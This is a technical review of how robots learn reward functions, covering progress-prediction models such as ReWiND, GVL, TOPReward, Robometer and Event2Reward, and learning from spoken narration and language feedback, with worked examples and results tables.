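The most common method in 2025 and 2026 trains a network to predict how much of a task is complete, given the video frames so far and a written instruction. No one has to label the frames by hand. A successful demonstration with T frames ends with the task complete, so frame t gets the progress label t/T. When the robot later practises, the network's prediction serves as its reward at every step.

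Suppose a demonstrator steers a robot arm by joystick to follow the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", pausing once and dropping the cup once. The last column of the table shows how many of five stages (reach, grasp, lift, bring to the shelf, set down) are complete at each moment.

| Frame | What happens | Label t/T | Share of stages complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper reaches the cup | 0.1 | 0.2 |
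| 2 | Gripper grasps the cup | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Arm lifts the cup | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Pause | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Pause | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Cup arrives at the shelf | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Cup falls back onto the table | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Gripper grasps the cup again | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 9 | Cup arrives at the shelf again | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Cup stands on the shelf | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The label keeps rising during the pause. It also rises by 0.1 when the cup falls, although the share of completed stages drops by 0.6. The label for the retry in frame 8 is four times the label for the same grasp in frame 2.

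Labels also depend on pace. In a demonstration without the pause or the fall, the task takes five frames, and the lifted cup in frame 3 gets a label of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The two videos look the same up to that point, so predicting the average, 0.45, minimizes the squared error. Over many demonstrations, pauses at different moments partly average out. But if most people hesitate at the same place, the network will learn to predict progress during that hesitation.

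These errors matter more when the robot learns by trial and error, because it stalls and drops things far more often than a demonstrator does. Training a network only on labels like these gives it no examples of falling progress.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how the robot uses it. Some systems use the predicted progress itself as the reward. Others start from a reward for completing the task and add the change in predicted progress, γp(t+1) − p(t). This is potential-based shaping, so a wrong prediction can slow learning but does not change the best policy.

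### Failures made from successful videos

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) create examples of lost progress by playing part of a video backwards. For example, a ten-frame demonstration might play up to frame 6 and then show frames 5, 4 and 3, so the progress labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the gripper had just picked up a cup, the reversed part looks like dropping it. They also pair videos with the wrong instructions and label every frame 0.

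The network may still learn a shortcut, such as counting frames. When the researchers gave it the position of every frame, its predictions followed time more closely in new successful demonstrations (a rank correlation of 0.85, up from 0.79), but its score for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The final version therefore marks only the first frame. Leaving out the reversed videos lowered the ranking score more, to 0.56.

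Robots trained with ReWiND reached a typical success rate of 79% on eight simulated tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, about twice the rate achieved with the next best reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and tell the robot when it had succeeded.

Reversing a successful video only shows the same events backwards, so the result won't include a coffee spill unless the original did.

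### Using a vision-language model without training it

Ma and colleagues used an existing VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without further training to estimate the percentage complete in each of 30 video frames. When the frames were in order, the model produced steadily rising estimates whatever the video showed. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model must judge each by its content. The first frame stays in place because many videos would look just as plausible backwards.

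They checked the ratings by sorting the frames from lowest-rated to highest and comparing that order with the true one. This *value-order correlation* runs from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for exactly right. On one large set of robot demonstrations, GVL averaged 0.74, whereas asking about each frame separately gave −0.08. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example. Wiping and stirring are a problem for this measure because their frames repeat, so they have no unique order.

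The researchers also used the ratings to give more weight to the demonstrated actions that seemed to make the most progress. Across seven real tasks, this weighting improved the cloned policy on four, made no difference on one, and made it worse on two. Those two tasks had the lowest correlations, and the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge them.

A high value-order correlation on successful videos is weak evidence that a reward is right, since a reward that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1. The measure is more informative when failed attempts are included. Shuffling the frames made a clear difference for these attempts, because without it their correlations looked much like those for successful ones.

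GVL worked poorly with openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected that these models could interpret the videos but were bad at writing numbers. In their method, *TOPReward*, they prompt the model with a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word "True", recomputed as more of the video becomes available. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward had a value-order correlation of 0.94 on 497 successful episodes, compared with 0.32 for GVL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on other data, GVL scored higher (0.57, compared with 0.43 for TOPReward), possibly because Gemini's interface forces the prompt into a chat format.

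TOPReward draws progress curves by rescaling the log probability of "True" to run from 0 to 1 within each attempt. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1% to 20% during a failed attempt. Its logarithm rises from −6.9 to −1.6, and the rescaled curve ends at 1, as it would for a success. The rescaled values therefore cannot be used to distinguish success from failure. Computing them also requires the whole video, so a robot that needs a reward while it works has to use the raw log probability.

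### Robometer and the use of failed attempts

Robotics laboratories accumulate many failed attempts that have no obvious progress label. If a cup fell just short of the shelf, it is hard to say whether the attempt was 20% or 80% complete, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model around such comparisons. They collected more than one million trajectories, which cover 21 robot bodies and include simulations, videos of people and many failures. Robometer is a VLM with about four billion parameters, fine-tuned to read an instruction together with eight frames from one video or from each of two.

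Training minimises the sum of three losses. One of these, the progress loss, applies to frames with a progress label. The network assigns probabilities to ten values between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when most of the probability is near the label t/T. The predicted progress is the average of the ten values, weighted by their probabilities.

The success loss trains a separate output that predicts whether the task is complete. Its target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for all earlier frames. Some operators kept recording after they had finished, so the researchers inspected ten videos from each source to find where the task ended.

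The preference loss applies to pairs of videos. The network estimates which video shows the instruction being carried out better, and the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0.22 for q = 0.8 and 1.61 for q = 0.2.

The preference loss trains the network on failed attempts that have no score by pairing each with a successful attempt at the same task. Other pairs combine a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task, whose progress target is 0 in every frame. A third kind pairs a clip played forwards with one that is partly or wholly reversed. Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so the network cannot use length as a sign of quality.

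Liang and colleagues tested the effect of each addition on attempts from three institutions, filmed in scenes that were not in the training data.

| Training | Correlation with time, successful videos | Ranking of attempts (Kendall) | Gap in final reward, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

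The Kendall score is 1 if the model orders every pair of attempts correctly and −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly. Without ties, a score of 0.31 means that 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The correlation in the first column hardly changes while the Kendall score doubles, so a test on successful videos alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

On average, Robometer's rewards had 14% better rank correlation than the best earlier models. Liang and colleagues also report a 32% relative gain in distinguishing successful from suboptimal attempts. That figure matches Kendall scores of 0.66 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward, a competing model, but their results table lists 0.64 for Robometer, which would make the gain 28%.

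They then used the rewards to train robots. In one test, a robot practised a single-stage task for up to 45 minutes, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The reported advantage of 2.5 times is the average of the ratios between Robometer's and RoboReward's final success rates on the two tasks, about 1.5 and 3.5. Robometer's success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative when robots learned from a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy recordings, and 4.5 times when it picked useful clips out of unlabelled recordings for a policy to copy. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, and the ratios are large partly because some alternatives rarely succeeded.

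Comparisons between Robometer and TOPReward differ depending on who ran them. In tests by Liang and colleagues, TOPReward scored 0.13 at ranking attempts, far behind Robometer. On the benchmark that accompanies TOPReward, it beat Robometer in value-order correlation, 0.94 to 0.86, but that comparison used only successful episodes. The evidence for using Robometer in practice is stronger, because the reward has to recognise failures.

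Robometer can evaluate only what the camera shows. A loose grip on a cup looks like a firm one until the cup slips. The model also receives only a few frames of a long task, so it can miss a brief event that matters later.

### Comparing moments within one attempt

A preference between two whole videos does not show when an attempt went wrong. In the cup example, the attempt succeeds but includes a fall that the reward should penalise. Robometer also has separate outputs for preference and progress, so its preference judgement influences the progress predictions only through the parts of the network they share.

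Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, apply comparisons to the progress predictions themselves. Annotators mark events such as stalls, losses and recoveries, and choose reference frames from before and after them. For a loss followed by a recovery, the penalty on a frame during the loss is

[p(loss) − min(p(before), p(recovered)) + m]²,

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative, where m is a margin. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 for frame 6, 0.7 for frame 7 and 0.9 for frame 9, and m is 0.1. The penalty on the fallen cup in frame 7 is then (0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.04, and it disappears once the prediction for frame 7 drops to 0.5. Nobody has to decide how much progress was left after the fall. Smooth successful videos still get t/T labels, which fix the scale.

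A version that continued training on relations alone satisfied the most relations, 59%, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a robot. The version trained on both relations and time labels satisfied 54%, compared with 42% for time labels alone.

It still helped policies learn. On four simulated tasks, success averaged 37% over the course of training with the combined labels, against about 20% with time labels alone. Adding preferences between whole videos to the time labels did not help. On real robots, 30 minutes of training with a fuller version of the model gave 60% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer.

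The same study shows that adding a learned reward can reduce performance. In one group of simulated tasks, adding Robometer's reward to the plain success signal lowered the final success rate from 66% to 56%. In another, the rate fell from 37% to 34%, which is within the variation between runs. Robometer helped in the other two groups.

Labelling relations takes more work than assigning t/T labels. Nie and colleagues started from about 100,000 robot recordings, which a language model and human annotators labelled independently. On one set of 8,146 attempts, they agreed about the main type of event 88% of the time. Adapting the model to a new real-world task took much less work, about a minute of annotation for five flawed attempts.

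### Physical Intelligence's value function

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a related prediction in _π*0.6_ to improve a large robot policy at the company Physical Intelligence. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, plus a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A network learns the value of each moment, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

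In the cup example, three steps remain after the cup falls in frame 7, so the frame's value in that attempt is −3. The network, however, averages over many attempts. Suppose half of all fallen cups reach the shelf three steps later, while the other half end in failures with a total penalty of 50. The value of a fallen cup is then −26.5. If a cup held at the shelf is usually one step from the end, its value is about −1, so the fall causes a large drop in value without anyone having to label it.

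These values guide the policy indirectly, through labels added to its input. For each recorded action, the method checks whether the value rose enough over the next few steps, after subtracting a penalty for those steps. If it did, the method adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input; otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels, and when it works on its own the label is normally "positive". The method always labels a human operator's corrections as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts do not intervene with consistent quality.

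On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran the espresso task for 13 hours straight. The person who marks the attempts has to supply any finer preferences. In one shirt-folding test, for example, an attempt counted as a success only if the collar faced up.

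### How much of this is inverse reinforcement learning

Sermanet and colleagues derived their reward from the maximum entropy model, but their independence assumption removed any comparison with what else the teacher could have done. Progress prediction learns how far along demonstrators usually are when the scene looks a certain way. It doesn't model choice, so it has no rationality parameter or list of alternatives.

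Learning from the timing of demonstrations still counts as inverse reinforcement learning in a narrow sense. If we assume that the teacher wants only to finish as soon as possible, the teacher's value at each moment is minus the time remaining, which we can measure from the demonstration. But this assumption fixes the form of the reward in advance, so the network learns what finishing looks like and how long it takes to get there, but not the trade-offs the teacher made along the way.

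In the two-path example, progress labels don't reflect how often the teacher chose each path. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning inferred a laptop weight from the teacher's eight trips by path B and two by path A. With progress labels, all ten videos end at 1, as they would if the teacher had taken A eight times and B twice. If path A takes 10 steps and path B takes 12, the reward that Amin and colleagues use comes to about −10 for A and −12 for B, so a robot that maximised it would carry the coffee past the laptop. To prevent this, someone would have to mark the trips by path A as failures.

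## Demonstrations with spoken narration

A teacher who talks while carrying the cup can point out bad trips as they happen. A remark like "oops, too close to the laptop" during a trip by path A shows that the trip was a mistake and why. To use the remark, a robot has to transcribe it, match it to the right moment and infer what it implies about the reward, and it can make a mistake at any step.

Early systems avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting speech by restricting what teachers could say. *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (Saran, Desai et al., 2022) describes a table-setting system from 2007 that accepted seven spoken comments, each tied to one feature of the task. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain et al., 2024) describes a 2010 system for giving a robot feedback while it practised, in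 which certain words had fixed rewards, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". A fixed vocabulary leaves no doubt about what a word means, but, as with hand-made features, the designer has to foresee everything a teacher might want to mention.

### From microphone to reward

In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) let people speak in ordinary sentences. Demonstrators wore head-mounted cameras and microphones and described their actions as they moved household objects around. Each video lasted three to five minutes and contained 14 to 30 short demonstrations. Google's speech recogniser transcribed the narration, and the researchers manually corrected its mistakes, which they say were rare.

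The transcript also divides the video into demonstrations. A new one begins whenever the sentence changes, and every frame until the next change gets that sentence as its label. With silent video, an algorithm has to find these boundaries from the images alone.

Given the sentence "the coke is on top of the book", a parser picks out the two objects and the relation between them. Object detectors, already trained on labelled photographs to recognize 3,000 categories, draw a box around each object, and the system discards frames in which it can't find both. A relation scorer then takes the position, width and height of each box and a numerical summary of the relation words, and outputs a score S for how well the arrangement matches the sentence. The scorer doesn't receive the pixels inside the boxes, so it can apply "on top of" to objects that nobody demonstrated, but it can't distinguish a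 full cup from an empty one.

The relation scorer had also learned from labelled photographs. To refine it, Tung and colleagues assumed that the sentence is true at the end of a demonstration and not yet true at the beginning. The loss for each pair of one early and one late frame is

max(0, S(early frame) − S(late frame)).

If the early frame scores 0.7 and the late one 0.3, the loss is 0.4, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss is zero once the late frame scores at least as high as the early one. The paper's printed formula reverses the two scores, which would penalise the correct order. However, its text describes the direction given here, and the scorer's results suggest that the training used it. A second small network sets a threshold for each relation, and this threshold converts the score into a reward of 0 or 1.

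The early frames make good negative examples because they show the same can and book on the same table, with only the arrangement different. People also tend to demonstrate related or opposite ideas one after another, such as putting an orange to the left of a bowl and then to the right. Tung and colleagues tested the detectors on 100 synthetic images per relation, half of which matched the description.

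| Training of the relation scorer | In | Behind | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| More photographs, random negatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Narrated video, early frames as negatives | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Guessing would score 0.50, so the scorer had learned something about "in" from the photographs but nothing useful about the other three relations. Random negatives didn't help. The last two rows use different negatives, but one also uses photographs and the other video, so comparing them does not show how much the early frames contributed by themselves. Still, the large improvement took very little data, only about ten minutes of the two hours the researchers had recorded.

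### Training a robot on the narrated reward

The next experiment tested whether a simulated robot arm could learn from this reward. The arm started with an object in its gripper, 20 centimetres above the table, and had to drop the object into a container about five centimetres wide. It made five moves, each forward, backward, left or right, and then let go.

Training with only a reward of 0 or 1 at the end failed if the arm had to make more than two moves, even when the simulator supplied the correct reward, because the arm so rarely succeeded by chance. Tung and colleagues therefore had the system generate a goal arrangement. It placed 3D models of the two objects in many random arrangements, rendered a picture of each, and kept the one with the highest score from the relation scorer. The arm then earned extra reward for getting closer to that arrangement. An error in the scorer could therefore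 produce both a bad target and a wrong judgment of the result.

| What the policy receives | Reward used in training | Success, seen objects | Success, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around the two objects | True | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Boxes around the two objects | Learned | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Camera image | True | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Camera image | Learned | 0.71 | 0.40 |

For this task the learned reward judged 95% of test arrangements correctly. With that reward, the policy that received boxes still did 8 percentage points worse on familiar objects and 28 points worse on new ones. A detector's accuracy on a balanced set of pictures is therefore a poor predictor of how well a robot trained on it will do. The image-based policy did no worse with the learned reward on familiar objects and did better on new ones. But it was the weaker policy throughout, and Tung and colleagues attribute its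 poor results partly to low-resolution images, so reward quality may not have been what limited it.

All of this was done in simulation, on one kind of task. The reward also depends only on the final arrangement of objects, so the system cannot use remarks about the route or the reason for taking it. Tung and colleagues planned to use more of the narration than its description of the final arrangement in later work.

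### What people say to a robot

Saran and colleagues recorded 18 people as they taught a robot arm to open a box and take out an object, and to cut a wooden banana held together with Velcro. Everyone taught by guiding the arm and also by doing the task with their own hands. The researchers asked half of them to narrate and told the rest only that the robot could watch and listen.

| How they taught | Asked to narrate? | Time spent speaking | Time taken up by errors |
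|---|---|---|---|
| Own hands | No | 58% | 9% |
| Own hands | Yes | 90% | 5% |
| Guiding the arm | No | 28% | 20% |
| Guiding the arm | Yes | 72% | 25% |

People talked less while guiding the arm, because moving it took their attention. The researchers had expected them to talk more, since guiding the arm is harder and people tend to rely on speech in difficult tasks. Those who narrated while guiding the arm also spoke less during errors (57% of the time) than otherwise (70%). Silence is therefore poor evidence that a demonstration is going well, and a robot that learned only from the narrated parts would miss some of the moments that most need explaining.

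Transcription was much worse than Tung and colleagues had found. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With Google's recogniser, it was 0.37 when people used their own hands and 0.59 when they guided the arm, so the researchers had people transcribe the recordings. The smallest words matter most for a system like the one Tung and colleagues built, because if the recogniser transcribes "in the bowl" as "on the bowl", the scorer learns the wrong relation from a good demonstration. These figures come from a recogniser of about 2021 and are not a guide to current ones, but difficulties such as muttering, restarts and motor noise remain.

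People talk about more than goals when they narrate a demonstration. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) asked 11 people to speak aloud while guiding a robot arm through six tasks, and recorded their gaze. Some began by summarizing the whole task, and some looked at all the relevant objects before starting. They said how slowly or carefully a movement should go, and repeated "keep going" for as long as it should last. They also complained about the arm's joints, admitted to a bad grip, and asked themselves how to pick something up.

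Teachers' warnings are especially useful for inferring a reward. One participant wanted to make sure the closing gripper wouldn't hit the table. Nothing hits the table in a good demonstration, so a silent recording contains this information only indirectly, through what the teacher avoided. But warnings are also easy to misuse, because a system that labels frames with whatever the teacher is saying would attach "hit the table" to frames in which nothing hits it.

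Participants also said things that weren't meant for the robot, such as that they were moving the arm to find out what it could do. A standard reward-learning method would treat this exploration as part of the demonstration, but a person listening would know to leave it out. Gaze gave a similar clue, since people who were struggling tended to look quickly back and forth between one of the robot's joints and the object. Ajaykumar and Huang present these as examples and did not count how often each occurred or train a robot on them.

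### Tone of voice

Saran and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell from speech when something was going wrong. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For people who narrated while guiding the arm, an automatic analysis of pitch, loudness and timing scored 0.56 on the box task and 0.55 on the fruit task, not far above the 0.43 to 0.47 of random guessing. Labels supplied by human annotators, such as "frustration" and "laughter", scored 0.89 and 0.80. Adding video raised these scores only slightly, to 0.90 and 0.84, and video alone scored 0.72 and 0.67. Because the labels came from people, the result shows that the voice contains the information but leaves open whether a robot could extract it.

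Their scores for detecting the steps of a task are even higher, at 0.79 to 0.91, but less convincing, because annotators attached the speech labels to the steps and errors they had already marked. In narrated demonstrations that people did with their own hands, there was speech during 42% of the time between steps, yet the label "normal speech" covered less than 1% of that time. The classifier may have learned only that a speech label indicates a step.

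In their first study, Knierim and colleagues tested what tone could add by letting 14 teachers say only "yes" or "no" as they watched a character move on a grid. The character had to take a nut to a squirrel without touching any bombs. A second participant, who didn't know the task, secretly controlled it. Nearly all the teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", but a robot could already tell the two apart from the words. A reward learner would benefit more if tone showed *how* good or bad a move was. Loudness was related to the quality of the move for only three teachers, weakly in each case, and for one of them the relationship was reversed. Across the whole group there was no significant relationship.

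The second study looks more promising but had only one speaker, who played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". A higher-pitched "yes" tended to accompany larger rewards (correlations of 0.13 to 0.37), and a higher-pitched "no" smaller ones (−0.12 to −0.77). The researchers added a training term based on pitch to T-REX, a method that learns a reward from attempts ranked from worst to best. The term pushes the network to give similar rewards to moments when the player said the same word at a similar pitch.

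| Game | Score with T-REX | Score with speech added |
|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 414 | 663 |
| *Seaquest* | 679 | 704 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,235 | 1,781 |

The added term uses both the word and its pitch, so some or all of the gain may come from knowing which moments got a "yes" rather than from its pitch. Each score is also the best of three training runs. The 14 teachers in the first study differed so much that a robot would probably have to learn each person's habits before it could infer much from their tone.

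### Matching words to moments

The Atari player sometimes commented on what had just happened and sometimes on what was about to happen, so Knierim and colleagues counted the rewards from half a second before each word to half a second after it. This one-second window is a reasonable compromise in a fast game, but it would be too short for a person who describes a ten-second movement after finishing it.

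Late speech could seriously harm the method that Tung and colleagues used. Suppose a teacher puts the can on the book but says "the can is on the book" only while taking it off for the next demonstration. The early frames for that sentence would show the can on the book and the late frames would show it in the air, so training would teach the scorer the opposite of what the sentence means. Tung and colleagues reduced this risk by having demonstrators describe their actions in the present tense.

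*EgoTL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter solution, in which 50 volunteers wore cameras while doing household tasks and announced each action before carrying it out. Software put a start and end time on every word, and a silence of more than two seconds marked the start of a new clip. The researchers also asked participants to put an unexpected obstacle in their own way, so that the recordings would include changes of plan.

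People who narrate a task before acting give reasons that they leave out when they describe it afterwards. In one example, a person explains that a chair is blocking the path and has to be moved first. Afterwards, the person typically says only "I moved the chair and continued forward". A robot that learned from the second description might move chairs that weren't in its way.

The method makes the narration less natural. Participants had to pass an English test and practise until they could reliably speak in complete sentences. The two-second rule would also split up the speech of someone guiding a robot arm, who often has to stop talking to deal with a stiff joint.

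Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on about 1,200 questions and answers drawn from these recordings. Average accuracy on five kinds of multiple-choice question rose from 47% to 68%. The largest gain, from 32% to 75%, was on questions about cluttered scenes, such as whether to move an obstacle before opening a door. The models used for comparison had no training on the dataset, so the results don't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of practice with this type of question. The study also didn't train a robot.

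### Purposes that go unspoken

By 2025 a single vision-language model could do the work of the parser, the detectors and the relation scorer. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 experienced football players taught tactics to a virtual player. They wore a mixed-reality headset, acted out each tactic twice and explained it as they went. The model then wrote a program that specified what the virtual player should do and under what conditions. The output is a program rather than a reward function, but producing it also depends on working out what the teacher meant.

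People often say "here" and "like this" when they teach, and a transcript alone doesn't show what these words refer to. The system therefore inserted each logged action into the transcript at the moment it happened, including the coordinates of any spot the teacher had marked. The model received this combined text and frames from the video.

On the first attempt, the programs met an average of 70% of the requirements on a checklist, with large differences between teachers. The teachers had read the checklist before they began, so someone teaching without one would probably leave out more.

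Kim and colleagues found that the model generally captured what people said but often failed to infer intentions from the video. For example, one teacher explained that the player should move to the side of the field to lure an opponent away. While demonstrating this, the teacher stayed close to the teammate who had the ball but never mentioned doing so. The model learned only the spoken part, so its player might go anywhere on that side, including far from the teammate. Narration can therefore make learning worse in one respect, because a learner that relies on the words may overlook a requirement that the movement shows clearly.

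Of the ten teachers with the most accurate programs, nine explained the purpose of their actions and seven said what to do if things turned out differently. But seven of the other ten also explained the purpose, so that difference is small, and 20 people are too few to settle whether such explanations improve accuracy.

There is still good reason to expect stated purposes to matter. In the two-path example, "I'm keeping away from the laptop" rules out the possibility that the teacher just prefers longer paths, while "I'm taking the long way round" only describes what the robot can already see.

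A model can also interpret a remark too literally. When one participant ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", the model cut the program short at that point.

### Narration added after the fact

Recording people who explain their actions as they work is slow, so for most large collections of first-person video, descriptions are added later. Participants in *HD-EPIC* (2025) watched recordings of themselves, paused at each action and said what they had done, adding how and why where relevant. 81% of their sentences are unique, compared with 22% in Ego4D, an older and much larger collection. For *EgoLife* (2025), annotators described other people's recordings aloud and reviewers corrected the machine transcripts, producing 361,000 short phrases that each cover 2.65 seconds on average. A phrase covering so little time is likely to describe a movement, and an annotator who wasn't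 there can only guess the reason for it.

Robot training in 2026 uses this kind of material at a large scale. *Ego Guidance* (2026) combines robot recordings with Ego4D and about a million captioned first-person clips covering 8,000 tasks. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, sorts the field into four categories by what researchers extract from such video: demonstrations converted to a robot's format, readable labels for actions and tasks, visual representations, and models that predict actions and their effects. None of these categories covers rewards learned from the wearer's own speech, and the approach Tung and colleagues tried in 2018 remains unusual.

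Some researchers now replace the human narrator with a model. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026), a video model generates narration from recordings of robots. The prompt specifies a list of short, single-action commands. This method costs little and keeps the wording consistent, and it may be enough for telling a robot what to do next. However, it can't supply the teacher's reasons, because the recordings show only the movement.

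## Combining language with inverse reinforcement learning

A person who hears "stay away from the laptop" during a demonstration understands that the teacher took a longer path to avoid the laptop, not just out of a preference for long paths. An algorithm needs a rule for turning the sentence into information about the reward weights, and researchers have tried several.

### One reward function for many commands

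The most direct approach is to make the command an input to the reward function. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained a network that takes a camera view, an action and a sentence such as "move the pan to the living room", and outputs a reward. They trained it with the maximum entropy gradient, one command at a time. To compute the normalising sum exactly, they divided simulated houses into grids and used dynamic programming. This requires the layout of each training house, which is no longer needed once the reward function is trained.

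The 1,413 tasks covered 76 house layouts. The commands came from templates, and a planner rather than a person produced the ten demonstrations for each task.

| Method | Success, training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| GAIL discriminator used as a reward | 67% | 50% | 28% |
| Language-conditioned reward | 67% | 52% | 36% |
| Network trained on the correct rewards | 86% | 74% | 66% |

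The reward transferred to new houses far better than the cloned policy, but the comparison favours the reward because the robot using it also had a planner with access to the new house's exact layout, while the cloned policy relied on visual observations. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with trial-and-error learning, the success rate in new houses fell to 8%, no better than cloning.

Much of that drop came from the difficulty of exploration, since even the network trained on the correct rewards reached only 9% this way. Shaping bonuses computed from the exact solution raised that network to 57.5%, but raised the one trained on the inferred reward to only 15%, so the inferred reward was also flawed. It contained small random variations. A planner ignores these because it takes the large reward at the goal into account, but a learner that has never reached the goal follows them.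 The inferred reward also often gave the robot credit for arriving at the destination while still holding the object.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) learned a policy and a reward together adversarially. A second network generated new goal descriptions for existing trajectories, so that training covered more varied commands.

### Bonuses for completed commands

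Language can also break a long task into rewarded steps. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019) does this for a part of the video game *StarCraft II* in which the player earns a reward only for each marine built. The "narration" is an ordered list of written commands, such as "Build a supply depot", rather than speech during a demonstration.

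They trained a model on 150,000 pairs of game states and commands to place each state close to the command it satisfies in a shared numerical space. During play, the agent collected a bonus and moved to the next command whenever the distance between the current state and the current command fell below a threshold. After 90 million steps, the agent built over 30 marines per game, compared with about five without bonuses. With reworded commands that the model had never seen, it still built 25 to 30.

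The training pairs came from hand-written detectors for each step, so the language made the commands more flexible but did not reduce the programming. The bonuses also lack potential-based shaping's guarantee of leaving the best strategy unchanged, because no later penalty cancels them. If they were large enough, the best strategy could be to finish the list and neglect the marines.

### Remarks as evidence about the weights

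Suppose the teacher watches the robot take path A and says "not a good move". Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat such a remark as a noisy measurement of what the teacher values. A sentiment analyser gives the remark a score ζ, and the model assumes

ζ ~ Normal(f·w, σ²),

where w lists the reward for each feature and f specifies which features the remark is about. Praise or criticism refers to whatever the learner just did. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to the features of that alternative. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names its feature directly.

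In the researchers' setup, each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, σ² is 0.5, and the remark "not a good move" scores −10. After a trip by path A, this remark applies equally to length and closeness, and Bayes' rule gives 9.6 for both w₁ and w₂. The signs flip because both features count as costs. If the teacher instead says "I don't like it near the laptop", with the same score, w₂ becomes 9.8 and w₁ stays at 0. These numbers are on a different scale from the 2.64 inferred from the teacher's choices. The researchers multiplied the analyser's output by 30 because that worked well in their task, so anyone combining remarks with demonstrations would first have to calibrate one against the other.

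The study tested the idea in a game in which a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who knows each shape's value, types messages between rounds. In 104 human pairs, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism, 34% included a description and 6% included a statement of what the learner should have done. Teachers started with descriptions and shifted to praise as the learner improved. New teachers then taught the models.

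| Learner | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Remarks taken literally | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0% |
| Remarks plus assumptions about what goes unsaid | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners had some advantage over the models because only the humans saw their scores. The third model treats a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as praise. After each remark, it also lowers the value of every feature the teacher left out. This suits a game in which teachers name the things worth collecting, but a robot that applied the same rule to "keep it low over the table" would start to penalize features the teacher may not care about.

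What people say also depends on how long the listener will act on it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) models a speaker who knows how many choices the listener will make before hearing anything more. In the same framework, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) finds that speakers prefer instructions or exaggerated descriptions when they are thinking of one situation, and truthful descriptions when they are thinking of many. If a teacher shouts "anything but the laptop!" as the cup drifts toward it, a robot that takes this as generally true will overestimate w₂.

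### When telling beats showing

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a similar game to compare teaching through language with teaching by demonstration. Teachers either typed messages or played the level while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, and others saw only what each object was worth.

| What the teacher saw | Score with messages | Score with demonstrations |
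|---|---|---|
| The learner's view and the values | 100 | 98 |
| Only the values | 59 | 105 |

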